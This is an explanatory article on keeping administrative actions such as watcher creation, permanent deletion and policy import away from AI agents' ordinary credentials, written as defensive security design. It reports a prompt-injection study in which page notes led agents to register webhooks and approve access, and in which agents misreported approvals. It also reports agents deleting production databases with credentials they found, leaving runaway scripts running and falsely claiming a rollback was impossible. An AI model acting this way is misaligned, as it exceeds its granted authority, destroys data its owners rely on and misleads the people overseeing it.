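# Separating administrative actions from ordinary operation in AI agent systems

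## What are control-plane actions in an agent system?

A control-plane action in an AI agent system changes what the system will later allow, do or be able to recover. Examples include loading new access rules, permanently deleting data, and storing an instruction that runs whenever a record changes. Ordinary actions, such as looking up or correcting a customer's address, are carried out under the rules already in force. Many platforms offer both kinds of action through the same interface, which matters more when the caller is software that chooses its own next step.

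An agent is a program built around a large language model. It receives a goal in plain words, plans some steps and carries them out through other software. The model only produces text, so when it needs something from outside, it makes a tool call by writing a structured request, such as a function name and its arguments. The program that hosts the model runs the function and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or act on information, so a harmless lookup and a bank transfer both qualify. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world.

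A service that receives a tool call needs a basis for deciding whether to carry it out. A credential is anything a caller presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a password, private key or API key. A token is a credential that a login service issues for a limited purpose. It usually specifies its holder, some permissions, an expiry time and its audience (the service that should accept it). Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may do what it is asking to do. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. They use the word "principal" for any entity, human or not, whose authority counts in such a decision.

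Suppose a company keeps its customer files on a records platform. Its agent reads and edits records through an interface at agent.example.com. The platform also offers three functions of another kind:

- Watcher creation. A watcher is a stored instruction that keeps observing data or events and acts or sends a message when a condition holds. Webhooks, subscriptions and scheduled triggers are all watchers.
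- Purge, which is deletion that the system cannot undo. A soft delete, by contrast, hides a record and keeps it for a set time.
- Policy import, which loads a set of authorization rules that replaces or extends the rules in force.

Administrators reach control-plane actions at admin.example.com. The agent path and the administrative path each consist of credentials, endpoints and code. The agent makes its ordinary requests through the agent path, and people use the administrative path to configure the platform or permanently delete its data.

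### From routers to cloud platforms

The term "control plane" comes from network equipment. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), a survey of terms from the Internet Research Task Force, assigns moving packets of data to the forwarding plane, widely known as the data plane, and deciding how to forward them to the control plane. It adds a management plane, which monitors, configures and maintains the devices. It describes the control plane as fine-tuning the forwarding tables to suit the network's layout, while the management plane changes those tables rarely and may set up all the rules at once. What cloud engineers now call the control plane is closer to this management plane. A policy import on the records platform is a management-plane task in the survey's sense.

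Planes divide a system by function, and engineers may or may not isolate them from each other. Haleplidis and colleagues allow for planes that run on separate machines and for planes that share a device and communicate through local calls. A diagram showing two planes is therefore no evidence that a credential for one fails on the other.

Cloud companies adopted two of the three names. *Control planes and data planes*, a customer guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines the control plane as the administrative interfaces for creating, reading, updating, deleting and listing resources, and the data plane as the part that does the service's main job. For example, launching a virtual server is a control-plane action, while the running server belongs to the data plane. AWS lists performance and availability as benefits of the separation, but not security. It says data planes break less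 often because they are simpler than control planes.

Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* describes a division that looks more like an access boundary. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, every control-plane request goes to a central management address, where a single service authenticates it and applies the customer's management features. Data-plane requests go to an address specific to the database or storage account and may need different credentials. The records platform's two host names follow this pattern.

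But the labels are a poor guide to an action's consequences. AWS counts describing a message queue as a control-plane action, although it changes nothing. AWS's *Logging data events* lists deleting a stored file or a database item as a data-plane operation, and Amazon's audit service doesn't log such operations unless the customer turns that logging on and pays for it. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* classes deleting a whole bucket, the container that holds the files, as a control-plane operation, which the audit service logs by default. Under the default settings, the log therefore records the deletion of a bucket but not of individual files inside it. Microsoft similarly warns that a lock against deleting a database does not stop users from deleting its data through queries.

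Writers on agents have broadened the term further. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* places agents in the data plane and uses the control plane to deploy, monitor and govern them. In IBM's account, the control plane also sits between agents and the systems they use, and applies policy before each action runs. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, uses "execution control plane" only for that check, arguing that identity systems govern who may act but not whether a particular action should run. Checking an action is different from changing the rules for later checks, and only changing the rules is a control-plane action.

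### A test by effect

Vendors label operations differently, so it is safer to classify an operation by its lasting effects than by its label. An operation is a control-plane action if it changes what the system will later allow, what will run unattended, or what the system can recover.

| Operation on the records platform | Changes later permissions? | Changes unattended work? | Changes what the system can recover? | Result |
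|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record, or list the existing watchers | No | No | No | Ordinary |
| Edit a record that has a version history | No | No | No | Ordinary |
| Soft-delete a record | No | No | Not during the retention period | Ordinary |
| Email a customer | No | No | No | Ordinary |
| Create a watcher | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Control-plane |
| Purge a record | No | No | Yes | Control-plane |
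| Import a policy | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Control-plane |
| Shorten the retention period for soft-deleted records | No | Yes | Yes | Control-plane |
| Share a file | Yes | No | No | Borderline |
| Edit the agent's memory | Not formally | Possibly | No | Borderline |

How dangerous an action is doesn't determine whether it is a control-plane action. An email to a customer can do real harm and can't be recalled, but it doesn't change the platform's rules or stored data. The company may well want a person to approve such emails, but that approval would manage a risk of ordinary operation.

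The result also depends on settings. An edit is ordinary because the platform keeps the old version. Without a version history, the same edit permanently destroys the old value, which changes the answer to the third question. Taken literally, the questions would then require an administrator for every typing correction, so the sensible response is to keep versions.

Sharing a file is hard to classify because it is routine office work but also changes what the system allows. A colleague who could not open the file now can. One workable test is whether the share stays within limits that an administrator has already set. If the policy lets the agent give named staff read access for a week, a share within those bounds does not change the limits, and the platform can reasonably leave it on the agent path. A public link, or a share that lets the recipient share again, changes the limits and belongs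 with the administrative functions. Where to draw the boundary is a judgement, and a hospital might draw it more tightly than a marketing department.

An agent's memory is text that it saves in one session and reads in later ones. AWS classifies activity on the memory store of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, as data events, which seems right for a note such as "this customer prefers email." A note that tells the agent to forward every new invoice to a certain address also changes no permissions, but if the agent runs on a schedule, the note works as a watcher. Whether a memory edit counts as a control-plane action therefore depends on whether the agent treats saved text as instructions and whether it ever runs with nobody present. Where both are true, a filter on the type of operation won't distinguish a harmless note from a standing order, because both are saved through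 the same call.

### Enforcing the distinction

A classification has no effect until some component enforces it. Security engineers usually split that work between a policy decision point, which checks a request against the rules and decides whether to allow it, and a policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the request and carries out the decision. On the records platform, a gateway in front of the database could be the enforcement point, and a rules engine behind the gateway could be the decision point. Surapani and colleagues want this check to run at each tool invocation, so that a broad credential from the start of the session does not authorize every later action.

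The standard for such a check dates from 1972. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that users with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a legitimate user who wrote programs to seize control of the machine. The study's central idea was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of authorized kinds of access. Anderson set three criteria for the mechanism that does this:

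1. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the checked program can alter protects nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same criteria.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two criteria hold.

Anderson applied these to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. If the supervisor is counted as part of the check, the check becomes far too large to analyse completely, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained between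 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

The criteria still appear almost word for word in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls. However, the catalogue does not assign the control to its low, moderate or high baselines, the sets of controls it prescribes by default. The criteria are also hard to meet. Fatmi measured how often actions in a prototype ran only with a valid authorization, and the figure in normal operation was 0.9993. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults that the test harness injected and to deliberately malformed requests. That may be right, but "always" allows no exceptions, and the measurements come from Fatmi's own harness on a single workstation.

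Anderson pictured the authorized accesses as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. In a matrix *M* of this kind, the cell *M*[*s*, *o*] lists the operations that subject *s* may perform on object *o*. An ordinary request by *s* to perform operation *r* on *o* succeeds if *r* is in *M*[*s*, *o*], and leaves *M* unchanged. A policy import replaces *M*. Sharing a file adds an entry to one cell, and creating a watcher in effect adds a row, for a new subject that acts by itself. Purging a record removes a column, along with any way to restore the object. Policy import is especially unsuited to the agent path because it lets the agent rewrite the whole matrix. Anderson's first criterion concerns the checking mechanism, but even a perfect mechanism gives no more protection than one the agent can rewrite directly if the agent can rewrite the permissions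 it checks.

Even an intact monitor can approve the wrong action. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no right to change. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information, although the compiler had no reason to change that file.

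Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and had no way to state which it was using. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that it uses one party's authority on a target that another party chose. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both name an object and carry the right to use it, so that the user who supplies a target must also supply the authority. He also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

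An agent is almost by design this kind of deputy. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who wants the task done, the model that picks the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that carries out the action can all be different parties. The model also reads text from strangers, and instructions hidden in that text can steer its choices, an attack known as prompt injection. Suppose an administrator adds permission to purge records to the token used by a company's agent. The agent's code hasn't changed, but the contents of a customer's letter may now influence which record it permanently deletes.

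### Relying parties

Anderson's scheme assumes that the system has identified the requester with certainty. On the web, a service gets that identification from elsewhere, and the service that depends on it is called a relying party. The term "relying party" has three related senses.

In WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, the relying party is the website that registers a user's key and later checks signatures made with it. Each passkey is tied to one domain name, called the RP ID. In OAuth, a standard for granting limited access by token, and OpenID Connect, which adds login to OAuth, the proof comes from a separate login service. The OpenID Connect relying party is the application that accepts that service's statement about who has logged in. A service that accepts OAuth access tokens has a similar role but is called a resource server. Attestation is cryptographic evidence of what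 a machine or program is and whether anyone has altered it, and its relying party is whoever uses that evidence to decide whether to deal with the machine or program. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) combines the token and attestation senses by defining the relying party as a service or application that must verify an agent's identity, authorization and attestation before granting access to a protected resource. OIDC-A is an individual's proposal, not an adopted standard.

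In each sense, the relying party accepts proof that it did not produce. Before acting, it must check that the proof was meant for it and for this occasion. The RP ID identifies the intended relying party for a passkey, and the audience does so for a token. In attestation, a fresh random number from the relying party can show that the evidence is not a replay.

An administrative relying party serves only control-plane actions and accepts no credential from the agent path. On the records platform, this is the service at admin.example.com. If the company's agent sends a purge request there with its everyday token, the service rejects the request because the token's audience field contains agent.example.com. It does so before checking any rule about who may purge.

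## Why does creating a watcher need administrative authority?

Creating a watcher is kept off the agent path because the platform keeps acting on that one request after it ends, with nobody present, until the watcher expires or somebody removes it. This is the reason even though creating a watcher looks more like ordinary work than the other two functions at admin.example.com. It deletes nothing and rewrites no rule, and most office software lets anyone set up an alert.

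### From registration to removal

Elasticsearch, a search database, has a feature named Watcher whose documentation covers many versions. Its watchers, known as watches, go through five stages:

1. Registration. A caller sends a request that contains a schedule, a condition and some actions. The service checks whether this caller may create watches.
2. Storage. Watcher saves the definition in an internal index, which is Elasticsearch's term for a collection of documents.
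3. Unattended execution. At each scheduled time, Watcher tests the condition and records the result in a history.
4. Delivery. If the condition holds, Watcher carries out the actions. Elastic's *Getting started with Watcher* mentions emails, calls to other companies' webhooks and new documents in the database.
5. Removal. Somebody deletes the watch.

A person approves a watcher once, at registration, and the later stages then repeat without them. A watcher that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day, so over 90 days it executes 25,920 times on one approval. If the agent created it with a token that expired after an hour, all but 12 of those executions would come after the token expired. A webhook that fires whenever a record changes runs an unpredictable number of times, because that depends on how often other people edit records. Watchers are a form of standing authority, meaning permission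 that remains usable after the task or session it was given for has ended. A saved "always allow" answer to an approval prompt is another.

### Whose rights a watcher uses

When a watcher reads a record at three in the morning, the platform has to decide whose permissions apply. The access matrix *M* needs a time for this, so let *M*[*s*, *o*, *t*] be the cell for subject *s* and object *o* as it stands at time *t*. If creator *c* registers watcher *w* at time *t*₀, the platform has four options:

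| The watcher runs as | What it may do to *o* at time *t* | If the creator loses access |
|---|---|---|
| A system account | *M*[system, *o*, *t*], often everything | It continues, perhaps with rights the creator never had |
| The creator, with rights copied at creation | *M*[*c*, *o*, *t*₀] | It continues with the old rights |
| The creator, with rights looked up at each run | *M*[*c*, *o*, *t*] | It loses the same access at its next run |
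| Itself | *M*[*w*, *o*, *t*] | It continues until an administrator changes its own permissions |

In an early release of Elasticsearch with the Shield security add-on, Watcher performed every action as an internal system user named `__watcher_user`, according to Elastic's *Integrating Watcher with Shield*. Creating watches required the "manage" privilege, which also allowed a person to manage the whole cluster, the group of machines that runs the database. Elastic's later manual page, *Security privileges*, lists a narrower privilege, `manage_watcher`, for watcher operations alone, but watches still ran as a system user. Someone with that privilege but no right to read the payroll index could apparently have created a watch that read it and emailed them the contents, which would have made Watcher a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

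According to Elastic's current list of privileges, watches created since version 6.1 run with the security roles of the user who created or updated them. Watches created before then, or while the security features were off, run as a system user that can read and write every index. A company that upgraded therefore had to find and replace its old watches. Elastic's *Security Privileges* records the same change in version 6.2 for datafeeds, the stored jobs that supply data to the machine-learning features.

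Bitton (2019) asked on the product's forum whether a person with watcher rights could use a watch to read indexes they otherwise could not. Another member, Ioannis Kakavas, replied that a watch runs with its creator's privileges and can therefore read only what the creator can. That is true of a new watch but may not remain true. According to Elastic's *Watcher limitations*, a watch stores its creator's permissions when it is saved and keeps them even if the creator's own permissions later change. If an employee moves from payroll to sales and loses access to the payroll index, a watch they created before the move can still read it.

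Search Guard's *Security execution context* documents the same choice in a comparable product and presents it as a benefit that watches consequently keep working after someone deletes their creator's account. That is reasonable for an alarm about a failing server, which shouldn't stop because its author left the company. It is much less reasonable for a watcher that an agent created after reading a misleading document, because disabling the agent's account wouldn't stop the watcher.

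Updating a watch needs the same care as creating one, because Elastic assigns a watch the roles of whoever created or updated it. An administrator who fixes a typo in an agent's watch may give the watch an administrator's roles.

If the platform checks the creator's rights at each run, the watcher can never do more than its creator currently can, but a useful watcher will stop working when its creator leaves. A separate identity works better for watchers that should keep running. An administrator can then inspect and withdraw the watcher's permissions without changing anyone's account. But someone must first grant those permissions, which is a control-plane action.

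### Agents that register what a page suggests

Limiting a watcher to its creator's rights helps little if a stranger decides what the creator registers. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measured how often this happened with agents that operate a browser in which the user is already signed in. The service identifies the user by the session, so it treats whatever the agent submits as the user's own request.

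The study had two scenarios. In the consent scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. A note on the page led to an approval screen on another site, where an outside application requested access to the user's account. In the webhook scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. The guide supplied an outside address, and registering it would make the service send the account's billing events there. The user had mentioned neither the application nor the address. Each note was two sentences of workflow text and did not tell the agent to ignore its task.

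Hossen ran the main experiments in June 2026 with browser-use, an open-source framework, and two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Condition | Runs in which the action completed |
|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Attack, written instruction to the model (Claude Haiku 4.5, consent scenario) | 7 of 10 |
| Attack, check at the service | 0 of 70 |
| User's task named the action, check at the service | 73 of 73 |
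| Harmless note in place of the attack | 0 of 92 |

The undefended attacks consisted of 53 consent approvals and 20 webhook registrations. The webhook registrations are the most relevant to watchers because the user had delegated setup work, which arguably included registering a webhook, but not the choice of where to send the billing data. A permission to create webhooks with no limit on their destination allows an attacker's address as well as a legitimate one.

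Claude Haiku 4.5 had a written instruction that only the user's task could authorize an approval and that page text was untrusted. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded (95% confidence interval 35% to 93%), and one of ten legitimate approvals failed. With the same instruction, only one of ten attacks succeeded on another version of the pages, whose addresses and markup labelled the parties' roles. The samples are small and the two versions differed in several ways, but the gap suggests that testing on labelled pages can make an instruction look safer than it is.

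The check at the service is the authority envelope gate. It identifies each sensitive request by a few details, which Hossen together calls an authority tuple. For a webhook, the tuple is the URL. For a consent grant, it is the application, the account and the scope (the extent of access). The authority envelope is the set of tuples that the user's task authorizes, and the service completes a request only if its tuple is in that set.

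Some runs used a small program to derive the envelope *E* from the wording of the task, and others took it directly from the configuration. The service had *E* before the agent opened a page, so text on a page could change *r* but not *E*. The envelope is empty for a request for a summary, and also for a request to complete whatever setup is pending, because that request contains no URL. A user who wants the webhook has to restate the task with the address in it.

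This design almost guaranteed the 70 rejections, since every attack task had an empty envelope and the test server offered no other route to the action. The more informative finding is that the agents submitted the request in every run. Some tried again after a rejection, which brought the total to 103 requests. The 73 authorized runs show that the gate doesn't refuse everything.

In a harder test, the task named one account and a page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the page's account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 reported the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs.

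The attacker could still influence the user after a request was rejected. In 49 of the 53 gated consent attacks, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step, and in two more it claimed that the approval had gone through. A user who follows that advice grants the access personally. The service should therefore report its decision directly to the user instead of relying on the agent's summary.

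Hossen's server was much simpler than a real service. It had no login, required no fresh authentication before an approval, and received the envelope directly from the test setup. A real service would have to recognize that an agent is controlling the session and obtain the envelope through a channel that text on the page cannot affect. The program that derived the envelopes recognized only two fixed forms of task, and the gate compared the scope with the pending request, not with the task. The server recorded approvals and registrations but issued no tokens and delivered no events.

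Outside the main experiments, with a less direct note on the labelled pages, the attack succeeded in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 on the older GPT-5.4. The 73 in 73 result is specific to particular notes, pages and models, so it can't be used as an estimate for agents in general.

On the records platform, admin.example.com rejects the agent's token regardless of what a page has told the agent, and no component has to interpret the user's task. This protection does not extend to an agent working in an administrator's signed-in browser. The envelope is more useful for watchers that the platform leaves on the agent path, where a valid token alone does not show that the user chose the destination.

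### Other resources with their own authority

An agent can also create servers, API keys, accounts and other agents, all of which may be able to act later. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of a task that is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only server. The payment is valid, the price is within the limit, and the agent has permission to place the order, but the server arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. The checks cover the transaction, but not whether the agent is allowed to use the server it receives. Zhu and Wang call this the post-fulfillment activation gap.

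Cloud companies already close part of this gap. On AWS, permission to launch a virtual server is separate from permission to give that server a particular role. On Google Cloud, a user needs permission to impersonate a service account, which is an identity for software, to attach it to a resource. Without such rules, anyone who could create a server could use the permissions of any identity that can be attached to one.

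Zhu and Wang propose a general version for agents. A broker, a service that holds powerful credentials for callers that have none, receives each new resource and quarantines it. The broker then checks with the provider what the resource can actually do, and activates it only if those capabilities are within the task's limits. The agent gets a reference to the resource but never its raw credential.

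The limits can cover combinations of rights as well as single ones. For example, a task may have the right to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both. They can also cap the number of active resources, which a budget cannot do when the resources are free.

In the tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further trial with Docker, which runs software in containers, none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container. Zhu and Wang designed these cases themselves, and their proofs assume that every new resource and every later use passes through the broker. That assumption fails if a provider gives a working credential directly to the agent.

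A platform could follow the same order for watchers. It would save a new watcher as inactive, work out which identity the watcher will use, where it will deliver its output and what secrets it contains, and only then activate it.

### What revocation has to reach

Suppose an administrator deletes a webhook that sends messages to an unknown address. Messages already queued may still go out. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that people easily confuse after a revocation. Future-use closure means nobody can start new work under the old permission. Effect closure means work that has already passed its permission check can no longer cause an effect that the policy forbids.

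To test the difference, Santos-Grueiro paused work after its permission check, withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, waited for the system to report success, and then released the work.

- NATS passes messages between programs. The test emptied its message store, and NATS reported no stored or pending messages. An application that had already received one still published the result in 30 of 30 trials.
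- Kubernetes manages software containers. After the test deleted the only rule that allowed a certain kind of request, Kubernetes refused a fresh request but completed the earlier one in 30 of 30 trials.
- Kafka stores streams of events on several servers. In 10 of 10 trials it wrote a record after reporting that it had deleted the permission, because one server had not yet applied the change. Waiting for every server to apply it was still not enough, since a request that had passed its check earlier could still write.

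The repairs either checked permission again late in the process, as in the Kubernetes test, or waited for work in progress to finish, as with NATS and Kafka. They prevented the forbidden effect in every repaired trial and let the required work complete. Waiting slows the system, and the full Kafka repair reduced median throughput by 15% to 19%. The tests with deliberate pauses show that late effects are possible, but do not measure how often they occur in normal use.

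These results suggest an order for shutting down a watcher. The administrator first stops the creator from registering replacements and disables the stored watcher. The platform then cancels queued deliveries or checks each one again just before sending it, and waits for any delivery already in progress. Credentials that the watcher contained or created are revoked last. These steps cannot recover data that has already reached the recipient.

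Credentials stored in a watcher are easy to overlook because they work without it. The early version of Watcher that Elastic describes could store a password for an outside service, and by default it saved it in plain text. Anyone who could read the index of stored watches could copy the password, and deleting the watch would not change it. Zhu and Wang describe a similar failure, in which an agent gets a refund for a purchase but the credential that came with the purchase keeps working.

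An administrator must also be able to find the watchers. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that compares coding agents to operating systems, reports that each tool has commands for listing and stopping background work, but that they are unreliable. Scheduled tasks carried over when a user resumed an earlier session, but the session's permission mode did not. The scheduled task in the test did not fire when the agent ran without an interactive screen, so a stored task doesn't always run.

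### Which watchers could stay on the agent path?

Many watchers are routine, and sending all of them to an administrator would make some agents much less useful. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that replayed news, market data and social media over simulated weeks. The agents could sleep for a chosen time, write a small watcher program, or manage their own scheduled jobs. On two tasks that required a browser, agents with scheduled jobs did better than agents that could only sleep, which sometimes skipped whole days. On a forecasting task, agents with scheduled jobs did worse, because they woke often and made their predictions more extreme.

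Agents can create watchers carelessly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, a chat service and a file system. Someone other than an agent's owner asked it to keep checking a file. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the person asked what would happen with ten files, the agent correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that were hard to stop, but it left both scripts running. In another trial, two agents relayed messages to each other for at least nine days, and one created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

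Limiting how often a watcher runs does not remove the need for administrative authority to create it. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system whose agent creates its own scheduled jobs, with default hourly limits of 20 unattended cycles and 500,000 tokens (units of model text). Those limits contain a runaway loop, but they would still permit 43,200 cycles over 90 days.

The test for file sharing in the previous section also works here. An administrator sets the limits in advance, and the agent may create watchers within them. Three limits address the main problems:

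- The destination is fixed. The agent chooses from recipients that an administrator has approved and cannot enter a new address.
- The watcher expires. The platform sets the latest possible end date and counts renewals towards it, because otherwise the agent could replace each watcher just before it lapsed.
- Each run uses the creator's current rights, so that withdrawing the agent's access also withdraws the watcher's.

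| Proposed watcher | Path | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wake the agent each morning for two weeks to check unpaid invoices | Agent | The agent acts through its usual endpoint, under the rules then in force |
| Email a customer's account manager about address changes for 30 days | Agent | An administrator has approved the recipient, and the watcher expires |
| Send every record change to an address from a document | Administrative | Nobody with authority has chosen the destination |
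| Keep a security alarm running after its author leaves | Administrative | It needs its own identity and lasting permissions |
| Purge records automatically after a year | Administrative | It repeats a control-plane action unattended |

These limits are easy to check when a watcher is a form with fields for schedule, condition and recipient. The watchers in Jin and colleagues' experiments were Python programs that could call the agent's tools, so a platform could not reliably determine every destination by reading the code at registration. It would have to enforce the limits each time a watcher called a tool.

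## Why is an ordinary delete permission not enough for permanent deletion?

Permanently deleting a record means both taking it out of use and giving up any way to get it back. An ordinary delete permission should cover only taking it out of use, because people can reverse that. If the same permission also allows permanent deletion, a mistake becomes irreversible before anyone has a chance to notice it. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, in this way. PocketOS recovered the data because its hosting company held copies that the agent could not reach.

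### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after an AI agent deleted the company's production data. According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April, it was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage attached to a service at the hosting company, Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but one request with it deleted the production volume, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

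Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts include the same request, so the parties agree on what the agent sent, but they disagree on much of the rest.

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Why the token could delete a volume | Every Railway token has full powers, and nothing warned the user | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account, and the choice wasn't obvious |
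| The volume's backups | On the same volume, and lost with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite |
| The data | Restored from a three-month-old backup, with later bookings missing | Recovered in full |

Crane wrote before the data was recovered, which explains why the two accounts differ about it. The dispute over tokens is harder to settle. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment. Those limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications. So a narrower token could have kept the agent out of production, but Crane's complaint that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes still seems fair.

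Press reports also vary. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than only in a test environment.

Crane also published the agent's "confession", which it wrote when he asked why it had deleted the volume. In it, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is poor evidence of the cause, because a model answers such a question by generating a plausible explanation and has no dependable record of what produced its earlier choice. Agents can also be wrong about simpler facts. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts how an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database in July 2025 and said that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback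 then restored the data. For PocketOS, neither party's account establishes how the agent came to target the production volume.

### The same deletion through two interfaces

Until August 2025, deleting a volume on Railway was final. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) then announced a 48-hour grace period during which customers could restore a deleted volume with one click. This applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, the website where people manage their services. The API, which scripts and agents use to send requests, still deleted volumes immediately, with no grace period.

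A Railway customer ran into this gap eleven days before the PocketOS loss. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer had a database service with two conflicting volumes and used the API to delete the one that held the production data. The thread mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard and that the API deletion was permanent. The thread records no recovery, so customers evidently can't count on Railway's disaster backups.

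After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended the grace period to the API, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups. These changes would have covered both April cases, as long as somebody noticed within two days. They leave several other routes to the same loss:

- Wiping. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported replacing a volume by accident. The reply was that a deleted volume has the 48-hour grace period, but a wiped one cannot be recovered. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.
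- Deletion inside the database. In *Volume data loss*, a customer found empty tables on a volume that was intact. A delay on deleting volumes does nothing for rows.
- Recovery settings. Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous archive of changes, so that a customer can restore the database to a chosen moment. When a customer disables it on a single-node database, Railway prepares a change that deletes the archive's storage.

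The broad token is also still a problem. Abdelwahab says Railway will look again at how customers choose a token's access, but so far this is only a plan. An agent that finds an account-wide token can still delete a volume, although the customer now has 48 hours to object.

### A deletion design with three states

A state machine lists the states something can be in and the permitted moves between them. On the records platform, a record is active, pending deletion (the state after a soft delete) or purged.

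| Move | Who may trigger it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Active → pending deletion | A user or agent, on the agent path | Within an administrator's limits on type and number |
| Pending deletion → active | Staff responsible for the record, or the agent for its own deletions | The platform hasn't purged it |
| Pending deletion → purged, on schedule | The platform's timer | The window has ended and no legal hold applies |
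| Pending deletion → purged, early | An administrator, on the administrative path | The approval names the exact records |
| Active → purged | Nobody | None |

These rules have to hold at every interface. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) describes a product that lets users delete and restore items through its dashboard, API and command-line tool, with permissions controlling who may do each.

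The scheduled purge needs particular care because it turns every soft delete by an agent into a delayed purge. If an agent soft-deletes 50,000 customer records and nobody restores them in time, the platform destroys them all. The agent path therefore needs a limit on the number of deletions, and a person needs to be told about large ones through a channel the agent does not control. Railway already sends an email with a restoration link when someone deletes something through its dashboard, which works if the agent can't read that mailbox.

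A deleted record survives only if somebody notices the deletion, decides to restore it, and starts doing so before the recovery window closes.

Suppose an agent soft-deletes a customer's file on Friday at 18:00, and the platform purges it 48 hours later, on Sunday at 18:00. An employee who looks for the file on Monday at 09:00 is 15 hours too late. A 72-hour window would leave the employee nine hours to restore it, but would be too short if Monday were a public holiday and the employee didn't look until Tuesday at 09:00. A week would cover both cases. For data the company can't replace, the platform could also hold the purge until an administrator has acknowledged the notice.

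PocketOS would have been well within 48 hours, since Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Some systems allow far less time. Kaya and colleagues report that ClickHouse, an analytics database, by default lets users restore a table within 480 seconds of dropping it.

An administrator should also control *W*, because shortening it can destroy data without anyone calling a delete function. If the platform calculates each purge time from the current setting, changing *W* from 30 days to zero purges everything waiting. It is safer to store the purge time with each deletion and apply a new *W* only to later deletions.

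Kaya and colleagues saw this kind of change in their experiments. An agent asked to free disk space on Kafka cut the retention period of the production audit log from seven days to four. Kafka discards data older than the new limit at its next check, by default within five minutes. On ClickHouse, another agent changed an expiry rule, and the database immediately deleted older orders.

### When an ordinary delete is a purge

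Those trials were part of a larger study of what determines how much damage an agent's mistake causes. In the main experiment, four small open-weight models performed tasks on nine database systems, such as tidying up a database or resetting the staging data. Certain rows were marked as protected. A trial counted as a permanent loss if protected rows were lost, the task didn't justify losing them, and the system's own recovery functions couldn't restore them.

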